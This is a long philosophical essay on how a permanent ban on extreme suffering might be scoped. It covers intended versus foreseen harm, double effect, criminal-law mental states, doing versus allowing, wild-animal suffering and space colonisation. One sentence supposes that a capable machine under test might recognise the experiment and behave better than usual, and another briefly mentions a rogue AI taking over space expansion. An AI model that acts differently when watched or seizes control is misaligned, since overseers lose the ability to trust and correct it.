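A drafter can defend a ban limited to extreme suffering without deciding whether such suffering is different in kind. Letwin's and McMahan's reasons for an absolute rule against torture concern abuse and self-deception, and would hold even if enough headaches could together be worse than torture. Mogensen offers a moral reason that also doesn't depend on the answer. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, the happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Some readers sympathize with those who leave and take this as evidence that no happiness could make up for the child's suffering. Mogensen thinks their sympathy reflects a rule against using an innocent person as a means; leaving does nothing for the child, but it keeps a citizen from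 taking part in the wrong.

He tests this by imagining that the child lives in a distant country and that the city doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy it. He then no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify letting her suffering continue. Mayerfeld's reaction to a similar case stays the same under that kind of change. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that the child's misery, though horrible, is mild compared with torture, so a believer in lexical priority could set the threshold higher.

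If Mogensen is right, the narrow ban is the version with the best support that doesn't depend on lexical priority, because it forbids deliberately inflicting agony on somebody, which is what the rule against using people is about. That rule gives much less support to a ban that also covers side effects or failures to rescue. To cover those and still limit the ban to extreme suffering, a drafter has to argue from how bad the suffering is.

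Someone who adds up small harms can still support a rule without exceptions. She may think that a day of torture is as bad as ten million headaches, and support the rule because torturing a person practically never prevents that many. This is a good argument now, but it weakens as the population grows. Among 10^28 people, a small improvement for each adds up to a vast total, so an agonising experiment that led to a cure for headaches could do more good than harm by her count. A permanent ban would have to last into such a future. To keep supporting it there, she would have to rely on the reasons about abuse and bad judgment, or decide that small harms don't add up after all.

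Believing in lexical priority, however, doesn't require leaving milder suffering out of the ban. Pinches can still be bad even if torture is worse than any number of them. Knutsson's 2016 introduction represents each outcome as a pair of numbers, with the extreme bads first and the mild ones second. The pair (−1, −5) is worse than (−1, −4), because the extreme bads are equal and the mild ones then decide. Wherever no extreme suffering is at stake, mild suffering counts in full. Mogensen's fifth premise implies that enough mild misery can outweigh any amount of happiness, so anyone who reaches lexical priority through his argument has to take mild misery very seriously.

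Lexical priority settles what to do when preventing extreme suffering conflicts with preventing milder suffering. If forbidding spiteful pinches took inspectors away from finding torture chambers, someone who accepts lexical priority should oppose the wider ban. If the wider ban left victims of torture no worse off, she would have a reason to support it, and would need some other reason, such as the value of what it would forbid, to limit the ban to extreme suffering. She also has to classify suffering that falls between a pinch and torture, such as the hunger of breeding birds on chicken farms. She can be certain that torture is worse than any number of itches without knowing whether that hunger belongs with the torture or the itches.

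## Intended and foreseen suffering

Many people who cause extreme suffering on a large scale don't want it. The foreseen-harm ban applies to them, but the narrow ban and the deliberate-harm ban do not. Choosing between these bans means taking a position on the old ethical question of whether it is worse to aim at a harm than to knowingly cause the same harm while pursuing something else.

### The doctrine of double effect

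Philosophers who think it is worse usually defend some version of the doctrine of double effect. On this view, someone may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, although it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas. He argued that a person may kill an attacker if she intends to save her own life and uses no more force than she needs. Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 sets four conditions:

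1. The act itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Michael Walzer added that the agent must accept some extra risk or cost to keep the harm small.

The usual illustration is two bomber pilots who drop the same bombs on the same town and burn the same number of civilians to death. One wants to destroy a munitions factory and would prefer the streets around it to be empty. The other wants the civilians to die because their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. According to the doctrine, the second pilot acts wrongly, but the first may be acting permissibly if the factory matters enough and he has done what he can to spare the town.

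The narrow ban has no such proviso. A general who burned a town to destroy one lorry would not break the ban, as long as he did not intend anyone to suffer. Defenders of double effect would condemn him under the fourth condition, so anyone who supports the narrow ban because of the doctrine needs other laws to forbid acts like his.

The doctrine also allows some intended harm. A dentist who probes a tooth and asks where it hurts is using pain to make a diagnosis, which the ban on deliberate harm would forbid. Even the narrow ban would stop researchers from studying cluster headaches by triggering them in volunteers. Both bans need an exception for consent, or they will outlaw some work that reduces suffering.

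### Rules that can't conflict

One argument for limiting the ban to intended suffering applies only to absolute rules. If a rule said that nobody may ever knowingly cause agony, an airline pilot whose engines failed over a city would break it whichever street he steered towards, because people would burn either way. He wouldn't break a rule against intentionally causing agony, because the burns are neither his goal nor a means to it.

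The duty-to-prevent ban creates such dilemmas more often. If fifty hostages are being tortured and the police can find them only by torturing the kidnapper's accomplice, the police break the ban whether they torture the accomplice or refuse. Under the narrow ban they must refuse, which is terrible for the hostages, but at least the rule gives one answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related problem. An absolute rule against causing death would forbid fighting off a murderer, performing risky surgery and endangering civilians in any war. A rule against intentionally causing death seems to allow all three.

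This argument is good but limited. It shows that an absolute ban should cover only things that people can always avoid, which include both aiming at agony and causing agony without first looking for an alternative. It gives no reason to think that foreseen agony matters less, so a drafter could accept the argument and write a separate rule on foreseen suffering, with exceptions.

### Using people

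In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tries to show that harming people for a purpose is in itself harder to justify than harming them as a foreseen side effect. He argues that someone who does this presumes that the victim is available for his purposes, which is a wrong on top of the harm. In *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Reibetanz (1998) objects that simpler appeals to "using people" would also make it wrong to benefit someone as a means, as when a school coaches a gifted pupil to improve its reputation.

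In what Quinn calls direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they come to harm through it. The harm itself need not be useful to him. The factory bomber gains nothing from the civilians' presence, so he harms them only indirectly. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) uses the same distinction to defend a secular version of the doctrine.

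If animals count as victims, this definition changes which bans cover farming. A farmer confines pigs because confined pigs produce cheap meat, and the confinement causes their agony. He needs the pigs, though not their agony, whereas a factory that poisons a river doesn't need the fish at all. A ban on agony caused by direct agency would therefore forbid the pig farm and permit the poisoning, which places it between the narrow ban and the foreseen-harm ban. But Quinn's argument doesn't support an absolute ban of this kind. He thinks direct agency needs a larger benefit to justify it, and he allows that the benefit may sometimes be large enough.

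### Do intentions make acts wrong?

Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a factory beside a children's hospital. She thought it would be odd to answer that it depends on what he would be intending. He is asking about the factory, the hospital and the war, and if those facts justify the raid, a pilot who acts from hatred may fly it too. T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that a bad intention shows something wrong with how a person decided, but doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. On his view, terror bombing is wrong because frightening civilians isn't the kind of military gain that can justify killing them, whatever the pilot intends.

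If Thomson and Scanlon are right, a ban should list the benefits that can never justify causing agony, such as revenge, entertainment or a confession, and not mention the agent's state of mind. Such a ban would forbid the same acts as the narrow ban in most cases and would be easier for interpreters to apply.

A defender of the narrow ban can reply that an agent's aims affect what it does next. If the civilians flee to shelters, the terror bomber follows them and the factory bomber does not. This difference could be large over a long future. An institution that aims at suffering will produce more of it as its powers grow, while one that causes suffering as a by-product has a reason to stop when a painless method becomes cheaper. This is the best reason to give intended suffering special treatment in a permanent rule, but it is weaker where the painless method never becomes cheaper or nobody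 looks for one.

### How close a side effect may be

Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the enemy to believe, until it surrenders, that the civilians are dead. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well, so on that reasoning he does not intend their deaths. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the deaths seem too close to the bomber's plan to count as a side effect, but they have no agreed test for how close is too close.

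The problem is easier in some cases of suffering. An interrogator needs real pain, because the prisoner talks to make it stop. But a ruler who burns a rebel in the town square to frighten the crowd only needs the crowd to believe the rebel is suffering, so convincing acting would serve the same purpose. If the narrow ban covers only what a plan strictly requires, it may permit public torture as a deterrent. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that a doctrine with such a narrow idea of intended means becomes "limitlessly permissive". He also criticises Quinn's proposed fix, which would cover the ruler's act because he deliberately made use of the rebel.

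Another repair is to treat anything practically certain to follow from the agent's means as intended. On this view the ruler intends the harm, but so does the factory bomber, and the distinction between intended and foreseen harm disappears.

### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers have had to make these distinctions precise enough for juries to apply. The Model Penal Code, a template that American lawyers wrote for state legislatures, uses four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, in descending order of blame. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, these terms replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) counts a result as purposeful if causing it is the person's "conscious object".

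LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, illustrates the difference between killing purposely and killing knowingly with the example of Wilma, who blows up an airliner to kill two of its hundred passengers. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she doesn't want the ninety-eight dead but knows that they will die.

To see what each mental state would mean in a permanent ban, suppose a health ministry plans to vaccinate 50 million infants. The vaccine will give about one in a million of them a nerve disorder that causes weeks of extreme pain. Without the vaccine, about 5,000 of them would suffer equally bad pain from the disease it targets.

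| Mental state the ban requires | Meaning | What it would newly forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aiming at the result | Giving infants the vaccine in order to study the pain |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | The whole programme |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Using this vaccine after learning of a safer one at the same price |
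| Negligence | Not noticing such a risk when a reasonable person would have | Skipping the tests that would have revealed the disorder |

The ministry can't say which infants will suffer, but it expects about fifty of the 50 million to, and the chance that none will is less than one in a billion billion. Most people would read the foreseen-harm ban as a ban on knowingly causing extreme suffering. Read that way, it forbids the programme but permits the ministry to do nothing while the disease hurts a hundred times as many infants, because doing nothing is an omission.

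Ordinary criminal law avoids this result in other ways. Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, so a court can consider whether the risk was worth taking, and the Model Penal Code has a defence for someone who chooses the lesser evil. A permanent ban without exceptions would have no such defence. A drafter could restore it by forbidding only unjustified acts that cause agony, but that is the kind of open-ended exception that Letwin rejected for torture.

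The difficulty grows with scale. A village doctor who vaccinates a thousand infants has about a one in a thousand chance of causing the disorder, and nobody would say she knows that she will cause it. The ministry knows that it will only because it gives the vaccine 50 million times. In a civilization much larger than ours, nearly every road, medicine and power station would be practically certain to leave somebody in agony, and a ban on knowingly causing suffering would forbid them all unless it allowed some kind of justification.

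### How people apply the distinction

Philosophers often support double effect by saying that it matches what most people think. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested this in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* by giving 332 visitors to a website pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, so that his body slows it and saves five people. In the other, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in front of it there. On a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory, people rated Evan's act about half a point worse. In all six pairs, they judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, by between a quarter of a point and just over one point.

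Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, found the same pattern in a larger web sample of about 5,000 people. In two closely matched cases, 56% judged the harm permissible when it was a means and 72% when it was a side effect.

These differences are modest, and some researchers have not found them. Zimmerman (2013) gave people a similar pair of stories and got 89% approval for both. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. It found a difference overall, but most of it came from studies in which the person who harmed someone as a means also touched him, for instance by pushing him off a bridge. In experiments that gave the two stories to separate groups, the gap was about one standard deviation with physical contact and 0.4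 without it.

The intuition that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect is weakest for impersonal harms. These would make up most of a permanent ban's difficult cases, because institutions rarely harm people through direct physical contact. Feltz and May note that contact might merely help people notice that someone is being used, in which case the intuition would still be evidence for the doctrine of double effect. But Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects also shapes nonmoral judgments. The intuition may partly reflect how people picture actions in general, which would make it weaker evidence about right and wrong.

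Most people also can't say why they judge intended harm differently from foreseen harm. When Cushman and colleagues asked participants to justify judging an action worse than an omission, 81% of the answers were adequate. For intended versus foreseen harm, only 32% were. In 22% of the answers, people said they were unsure how to justify their judgments, and in 17% they denied any moral difference between the two stories. The drafters of a permanent clause can't rely on later interpreters to work out its reason from common sense, because most people today can't.

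The word "intentionally" causes a different problem, because people apply it differently to harmful and helpful side effects. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) told 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme after learning that it will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment at all, and the harm occurs. Of those who read this version, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme instead helped the environment and he cared just as little, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. A story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire produced a similar split among 42 people. Across both experiments, people who blamed or praised the agent more were also more likely to call the side effect intentional.

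Other researchers have repeated the chairman study many times. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two successful replications, including a large project that found a slightly stronger effect than Knobe did. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, and 90.5% called the harm intentional while 7.5% called the help intentional. The effect was weaker among first-generation immigrants and stronger among managers. It may not be universal, since Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, failed to reproduce it with 416 Iranian students and 16 different stories. Either the stories or the language could explain the failure.

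Lawyers who use the Model Penal Code would say that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally. The Code, as printed in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, defines "intentionally" as "purposely", and harming the environment was not his purpose. Most of the people in the park thought he did harm it intentionally. So if a ban forbids "intentional" agony and its interpreters don't keep to the lawyers' definition, they will stretch it to cover the side effects of projects they dislike and read it narrowly for projects they admire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower seems to kill him intentionally, while someone who does it to save five people seems not to.

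A drafter can reduce this risk by leaving the word out. The clause could forbid causing agony "as an end or as a means" and include worked examples such as the interrogator, the ruler in the square and the vaccine. A definition won't stop disapproval from influencing judges, but later critics could cite it.

### Institutions, markets and machines

Much large-scale suffering comes from organizations like the company in Knobe's chairman example. A company can have aims in a fairly ordinary sense. It adopts a plan through its own procedures, the plan guides what its staff do, and the board drops the plan if it no longer serves the company's goal. If a prison contractor's minutes show that it kept cells freezing so that inmates would sign confessions, the company used their suffering as a means, even if half the board voted for the plan without reading it.

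Knowledge is harder to attribute to a company. Staff in one department may know that a boiler leaks scalding steam, and staff in another may know that people sleep in the next room, while nobody in the company knows both. If a ban applied only when one person knew all the relevant facts, it would give companies a reason to keep their departments from sharing information.

Markets can cause suffering that nobody intends. Shoppers want cheap eggs and farmers want to stay in business, and as a result hens spend their lives in cages. A ban on intended suffering alone would not apply to the shoppers or the farmers. A ban that also covered foreseen suffering could apply to the farmers, but it would work better if applied to the government that licenses the cages, because the government sets policy deliberately and can change the rules for everyone at once.

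AI systems make it less clear what counts as an intention. If an intention is just a step in a plan that steers behaviour, a chess program can intend to sacrifice its queen. If an intention requires conscious thought, perhaps no machine has one, and a machine could torture people without breaking the narrow ban. A drafter could avoid the question by asking whether the goal would still be achieved if the suffering were removed and everything else stayed the same. If not, the suffering was a means to the goal. By this test, a torturer uses pain as a means to a confession, but an egg farmer does not use the hens' distress as a means to eggs, since there would still be eggs without it.

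This test can be applied without knowing what anyone intended. If an engineer sets up an automatic search for programs that learn quickly, and it settles on programs that feel something like agony when they make mistakes, the test counts the agony as a means because the learning depends on it, even though nobody planned it. Investigators could also rerun a machine with a painless route to its goal and see whether the machine takes it. They can't do this with an interrogator, although a capable machine might recognise the experiment and behave better than usual. The test still doesn't cover the ruler in the square, because a convincing fake would frighten the crowd just as much, so the ban would have to name that case separately.

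Programming a machine also turns split-second reactions into policies. Patrick Lin imagines a self-driving car on a cliff road that meets a school bus in its lane and must either hit it or go over the edge. A human driver would have no time to plan, but the manufacturer decides years ahead for every car it sells, and can be nearly certain that someone will be crushed or burned as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives reasons to doubt that verdicts about trolley cases are a reliable guide for programming such cars. One is that these verdicts leave out duties to passengers, other drivers and pedestrians.

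### Foreseeability and care

A rule about foreseeable suffering covers what a careful agent in the same position would have predicted. Unlike a rule about known suffering, it doesn't reward people for avoiding knowledge of the consequences, and it applies as easily to a company or a machine as to a person. But careful agents make mistakes too. Many doctors have believed that opioids hasten death in dying patients, although specialists in palliative care agree that properly adjusted doses rarely do. This belief may have led doctors to leave pain untreated. A permanent ban on foreseeable harm could entrench such errors. It would also expand without amendment as forecasting improved, until it covered the side effects of almost everything.

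A duty of care governs how people act but doesn't forbid every bad result. Under the customary law of war, for example, attackers must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians, and must give effective advance warning unless circumstances don't permit it. A similar duty concerning suffering would let the vaccine ministry go ahead, but would require it to test for the disorder, look for a safer vaccine, treat the infants the vaccine hurts and stop if the balance changed.

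A duty to take feasible precautions could be absolute without creating the dilemma of the pilot over the city, because anyone can fulfil it. The pilot fulfils it by steering towards the emptier street. A drafter could therefore combine the narrow ban with a permanent duty of care towards everyone whom a project might leave in agony.

The word "feasible" leaves the duty open to self-serving interpretation. A farmer will say that no affordable barn could spare his pigs, and an interpreter who wants cheap pork will accept that. The duty also sets no upper limit on suffering, so an institution that had taken every reasonable precaution could go on causing agony to any number of beings forever. The foreseen-harm ban would prevent this, but it would also prohibit the vaccine.

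## Suffering left unprevented among wild animals and alien life

The health ministry could comply with the foreseen-harm ban by withholding its vaccine and letting the disease spread, because only the duty-to-prevent ban and the widest ban cover omissions. Including omissions could change a permanent ban more than any other choice of scope, because people probably cause only a small part of the extreme suffering on Earth.

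### Doing harm and allowing it

In 1975, James Rachels made the best-known attack on the moral difference between doing and allowing harm. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If most killings are worse than most failures to save, he argues, other factors must explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out his argument and the replies to it.

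Scott Hill replies that the cases don't match, because Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance to merely let him die. Hill imagines a third man who finds the boy drowning and kills him anyway. This seems worse than what Smith or Jones did, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan, though a critic of the distinction, also doubts Rachels's inference, because a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another.

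Warren Quinn's answer is the most useful to someone drafting the ban. He claims only that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, so an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to save can still be equally bad. He compares this with privacy, where the police may enter a house on weaker grounds than a neighbour may, but a police break-in without any grounds is at least as bad as a neighbour's. If Quinn is right, a rule against causing agony can come close to being absolute, while a rule against failing to prevent it must allow for excuses.

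Philippa Foot explains the difference between doing and allowing harm by appealing to rights. A right against interference is usually stronger than a right to be helped, and starting a harmful chain of events is interference, while failing to stop one usually isn't. Quinn adds that if others could injure me whenever they would gain more than I lost, my body would belong to the community and not to me. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't show why these rights should have priority rather than, say, rights over the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard tries to supply the missing reason. She argues that my body and belongings are mine only if other people aren't free to damage them or to demand them whenever they need help, so I need both a rule against doing harm and a permission to allow it.

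Some critics think that our intuitions here come from how we describe a choice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about treatments for a disease expected to kill 600. When one option was described as saving 200 for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when the same option was described as 400 deaths. Frances Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. It still seems wrong for a driver to run over a man in the road, even if that is the only way to get five people to hospital in time for an anti-venom they need before a plague of snakes arrives.

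Peter Singer's argument for helping strangers doesn't depend on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. He holds that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone can accept that he must ruin his clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond and still think that drowning her himself would be worse. Foot, Quinn and Woollard give good reasons to treat omissions more leniently than acts, but none of those reasons shows that a civilization with vast spare resources may ignore agony it could easily stop.

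### What a ban on omissions has to reach

Anyone can usually comply with a ban on doing harm by doing nothing. Andreas Mogensen and Will MacAskill argue that this is a problem for the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Almost everything we do will have unforeseeable harmful effects in the distant future, so if doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, we should do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when, judged in advance, the act raises somebody's risk of harm. Her reply wouldn't help the vaccine ministry if the ban applies even when vaccination lowers an infant's overall risk.

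A ban on omissions removes the reward for passivity. It also avoids some hard questions about whether someone did harm or merely allowed it. Suppose a park service feeds a herd of elk every winter and keeps wolves out with a fence. On Jeff McMahan's account, someone who withdraws protection that he provided merely allows harm if the protection needed his continued effort or had not yet started to work. So if the service stops the feeding, it allows the elk to starve, but if it removes the fence, it probably harms them. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland would put removing the fence in a third category between doing and allowing. Lawyers would have to decide who is right under the foreseen-harm ban, but not under the duty-to-prevent ban, as long as the elk suffer extremely and the service could have prevented it.

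But the second ban would also apply to every other herd, including those that no service has ever fed. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives a figure of about 70 billion land animals killed for meat in 2020. An often-quoted rough estimate is that ten quintillion insects are alive at any one time, over a hundred million times as many. Nobody knows whether insects can suffer, but even without them there are a very large number of wild fish, birds, frogs and rodents. A permanent ban would also cover the descendants of all these animals, and O'Brien (2024) argues that the case for giving priority to the long-run future applies to animals at least as well as to humans.

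### How much suffering there is in nature

The usual argument for pessimism about nature is that the typical animal lives briefly and dies painfully. In a stable population, each breeding pair leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed. If a pair of fish produces 10,000 eggs, about 9,998 of the offspring die before breeding, many of them soon after hatching, from hunger or predation. That count includes some that die before they can feel anything.

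The economist Yew-Kwang Ng turned this into a model in 1995. Suppose that *n* animals fail to breed for every one that succeeds, that the successful animal enjoys itself and the others suffer, and that both feelings use up bodily resources. Natural selection widens the gap between success and failure as far as a fixed budget allows, because the gap motivates the animal. If C<sub>E</sub> is the cost of the enjoyment E and C<sub>S</sub> is the cost of the suffering S, each failing animal adds to the bill, and the best allocation satisfies

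n × E′(C<sub>E</sub>) = S′(C<sub>S</sub>)

where the primes mean the extra feeling from one more unit of resources. As long as extra resources bring less and less extra feeling, it follows that each failing animal suffers less than the successful one enjoys. Ng thought that the sheer number of failures would still make total suffering, n × S, greater than E. He called this the Buddhist Premise.

Groff and Ng (2019) corrected the mistake in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* The result depends on how fast returns diminish, not just on whether they do. In their example, feeling grows as the cost raised to the power ¾, so E equals n³ × S, far more than n × S. The table applies the same formula to a species in which 100 animals fail for each one that breeds.

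| Feeling grows as cost to the power | Enjoyment of one success, compared with the suffering of one failure | Balance for the species |
|---|---|---|
| ¾ | 1,000,000 times | Enjoyment 10,000 times greater |
| ½ | 100 times | Equal |
| ⅓ | 10 times | Suffering 10 times greater |

Nobody knows the true power, or whether the relation has this form. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, which fits how people perceive changes in other stimuli. With that curve, a high failure rate can shift the balance either way, and a bigger budget for feelings shifts it towards suffering. If a bigger budget means a more intense inner life, the pessimistic view could be right about mammals and wrong about fish.

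The correction mattered because many people had relied on the original. In his blog post *How much do wild animals suffer*, Freitas-Groff (2019), who is the same Groff, found that works on the subject often cite several sources for the claim that suffering predominates, and that those sources all cite Ng's paper. He stressed that the new result doesn't show that enjoyment predominates, and he agreed in a later exchange that arguments of this sort deserve little weight.

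*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (Gloor 2026) explains why such arguments deserve little weight. The corrected model suggests that evolution reduces suffering that an animal can hardly avoid. This is plausible for an adult mayfly, which lives a day or two and has little use for a healthy leg, but implausible for a sea turtle. Most hatchlings die young, but every turtle that breeds is a survivor that needed its limbs for decades, so selection has not favored hatchlings that feel less pain when a bird bites them. Hunger can't fade as it becomes more frequent either, because an animal that got used to being hungry would stop looking for food. Internal parasites and arthritis cause pain that does the animal no good, and evolution barely acts against it if the animal can still breed. No comparable pleasure offsets chronic pain, because an animal in permanent bliss would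 neglect to eat.

Gloor concludes that we should stay uncertain or study the lives of particular animals. Uncertainty about whether happiness outweighs suffering matters less for a ban on extreme suffering, because a gazelle that hyenas eat alive is in agony whether or not gazelles enjoy life on the whole. Only a drafter who wanted to weigh happiness against suffering would need to know the balance. The intensity of the suffering matters more. Starvation and parasites may cause weeks of what Welfare Footprint calls disabling pain and only minutes of excruciating pain, so the severity threshold determines whether the ban covers most of an animal's suffering or only its death.

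### Whether anyone should intervene

Several philosophers think people have some duty to help wild animals. Catia Faria notes that we believe we should help people harmed by floods or disease, even when nobody is to blame. She argues that unless species matters in itself, we should help animals in the same position when we can do so without causing greater harm. Oscar Horta also calls for intervention where practicable. McMahan wrote in the New York Times in 2010 that people of good will should hope for the gradual extinction of predators, which alarmed many readers. The economist Tyler Cowen has proposed much milder steps, such as not reintroducing or protecting predators.

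Kyle Johannsen accepts a duty to help wild animals but thinks the duty not to harm them is stronger. Brian Tomasik has considered destroying habitats so that fewer animals are born into bad lives, and has suggested replacing grass lawns with gravel. Johannsen rejects deliberate habitat destruction because he thinks animals have a claim not to be killed or driven out, and he defends cautious efforts to improve their lives instead. The duty-to-prevent ban requires prevention without restricting the means, so officials could choose painless sterilisation over medicine if it were cheaper. The objection that preventing all suffering favours an empty world starts from that freedom. A drafter who agrees with Johannsen has to add the stronger duty not to harm to the text.

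Delon and Purves, in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, accept that suffering gives us a reason to prevent it, but argue that we can't predict whether a large intervention in an ecosystem would reduce suffering or increase it. If an agency vaccinated foxes against rabies, for example, more foxes would survive to eat voles, and more foxes would starve in a hard winter. Gene editing could do much more good and much more damage, and Tomasik has worried that altering pain sensitivity across wild populations could disrupt ecosystems and cause extinctions. Supporters of intervention answer that charities working with people also have untraceable side effects. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) defends a precautionary approach, which takes the risks seriously without treating them as a reason to leave nature alone.

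The sceptics currently have the stronger case on large projects. Even some sympathisers agree. *Why I No Longer Prioritize Wild Animal Welfare*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, tentatively concludes that helping farmed animals will do more good for the money over the next ten years. Ng distinguishes the short run from the long run, and starts with mild measures such as larger cages for chickens and a ban on cutting up live eels. Ignorance is a reason for drafters to require prevention only where they expect it to reduce suffering. But ignorance is a temporary excuse and the ban is meant to last, so it is no reason to exempt wild animals forever.

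Another objection appeals to autonomy. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think that wild animals form something like sovereign communities, with a right to run their own lives. Horta replies that a community in which almost all the young die soon after birth is more like a failed state, where outsiders may step in. The autonomy objection is fairly strong for elephants, which raise their young and seem able to manage their own lives, but very weak for newly hatched cod.

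Some environmental ethicists value wild processes for their own sake, and would count a managed savannah as a loss even if every animal in it were better off. The usual reply is that nobody appeals to wildness when malaria, a natural disease, threatens a child. This shows that agony usually outweighs wildness in our judgments about people, but wildness could still have some value. Exempting the savannah would be especially hard to justify for someone who limits the ban to extreme suffering because she gives that suffering lexical priority, since she would have to rank the loss of wildness with torture.

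### Rescuing aliens

Life on other planets, if there is any, may contain the same kind of suffering. The philosopher David Pearce uses the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to relieve it. Read literally, the duty-to-prevent ban requires such missions as soon as they are possible. It would also require searching for alien life, since a civilization that never looked would not know about the suffering it had a duty to prevent.

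In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) likes the idea of rescue missions to other planets but doubts that they would reduce suffering. Nobody has found alien life, and most of it, if it exists, is probably something like bacteria or plants. Environmentalists would ask the rescuers to leave alien habitats alone, and others wouldn't want to spend the energy unless they could mine the planets. His most serious worry is that the same rockets could also spread suffering. Planets use a tiny fraction of their stars' energy, and a civilization that harnessed more of it could run vastly more computation than biology does, some of which might suffer. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness.

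One reply is that if we don't colonize space, someone worse may. Tomasik illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose alien colonizers would cause 1 unit of suffering and humane colonizers from Earth would cause half a unit. If Earth's colonizers were sure to stay humane, expansion would reduce suffering whenever the chance of aliens coming was above 50%. But ruthless competition or a rogue AI might take over the expansion. If there is an even chance of a takeover as bad as alien colonization, the expected harm from Earth rises to 0.75 units, and the chance of aliens coming has to exceed 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident, though he is uncertain whether expansion would increase or reduce suffering overall.

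Other writers put more weight on what expansion could achieve. Baum (2016) argues that space matters enormously if good and bad consequences count equally wherever they occur, although he thinks we should now focus mainly on preventing catastrophes that would end civilization. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* accepts that any plan for settling space should consider the risks of vast suffering, but warns that scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing there. Neither work gives rescuing wild animals or aliens from suffering as the reason to expand into space.

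A duty that required expansion would also be harder to enforce. DiGiovanni notes that the distances between settled systems could severely reduce their ability to coordinate. A settlement that drifted from the ban could inflict agony for centuries before its founders learned of it, and they would then have a duty to rescue its victims too. So under the duty-to-prevent ban, a civilization might breach its duty by staying home, but expanding might make worse breaches possible.

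### Seeding planets

Directed panspermia means deliberately sending life to other planets, for instance in capsules of microbes. Any resulting suffering would look natural, and the senders might be long extinct when the first animal appeared, but sending the life would still be an act. In Foot's terms, the senders start a harmful sequence of events, whereas a civilization that leaves an inhabited planet alone only fails to stop one. So the drafter of a ban can consistently forbid seeding planets with life and reject any duty to rescue animals already living on them.

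Biocentrists, who hold that life is valuable in itself, have a strong reason to want to seed other planets with life. According to Sandberg and Soryl's *To seed or not to seed* (2025), seeding would make life more abundant and protect it against extinction on Earth, but could also create suffering on an astronomical scale if sentient animals evolved. Koberlein's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that they argue against it for now. In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021), Gary O'Brien makes an argument that doesn't depend on adding up pleasure and pain. He argues that people who create sentient beings take on duties to them, and that nobody could meet those duties to animals that will live a billion years from now. O'Brien also thinks that natural selection makes suffering likely to prevail on a seeded planet, a claim that Groff and Ng's correction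 weakens but doesn't rule out.

Whether seeding breaks the foreseen-harm ban depends on how confident the senders must be that it will cause agony. A single capsule may well come to nothing, so its senders couldn't be practically certain of causing agony. If they launched a million capsules, they might be, just as the vaccine ministry could be certain when a village doctor couldn't. A rule that explicitly named seeding would avoid the question. The narrow ban and the deliberate-harm ban wouldn't cover seeding, because nobody proposes it in order to make anything suffer.

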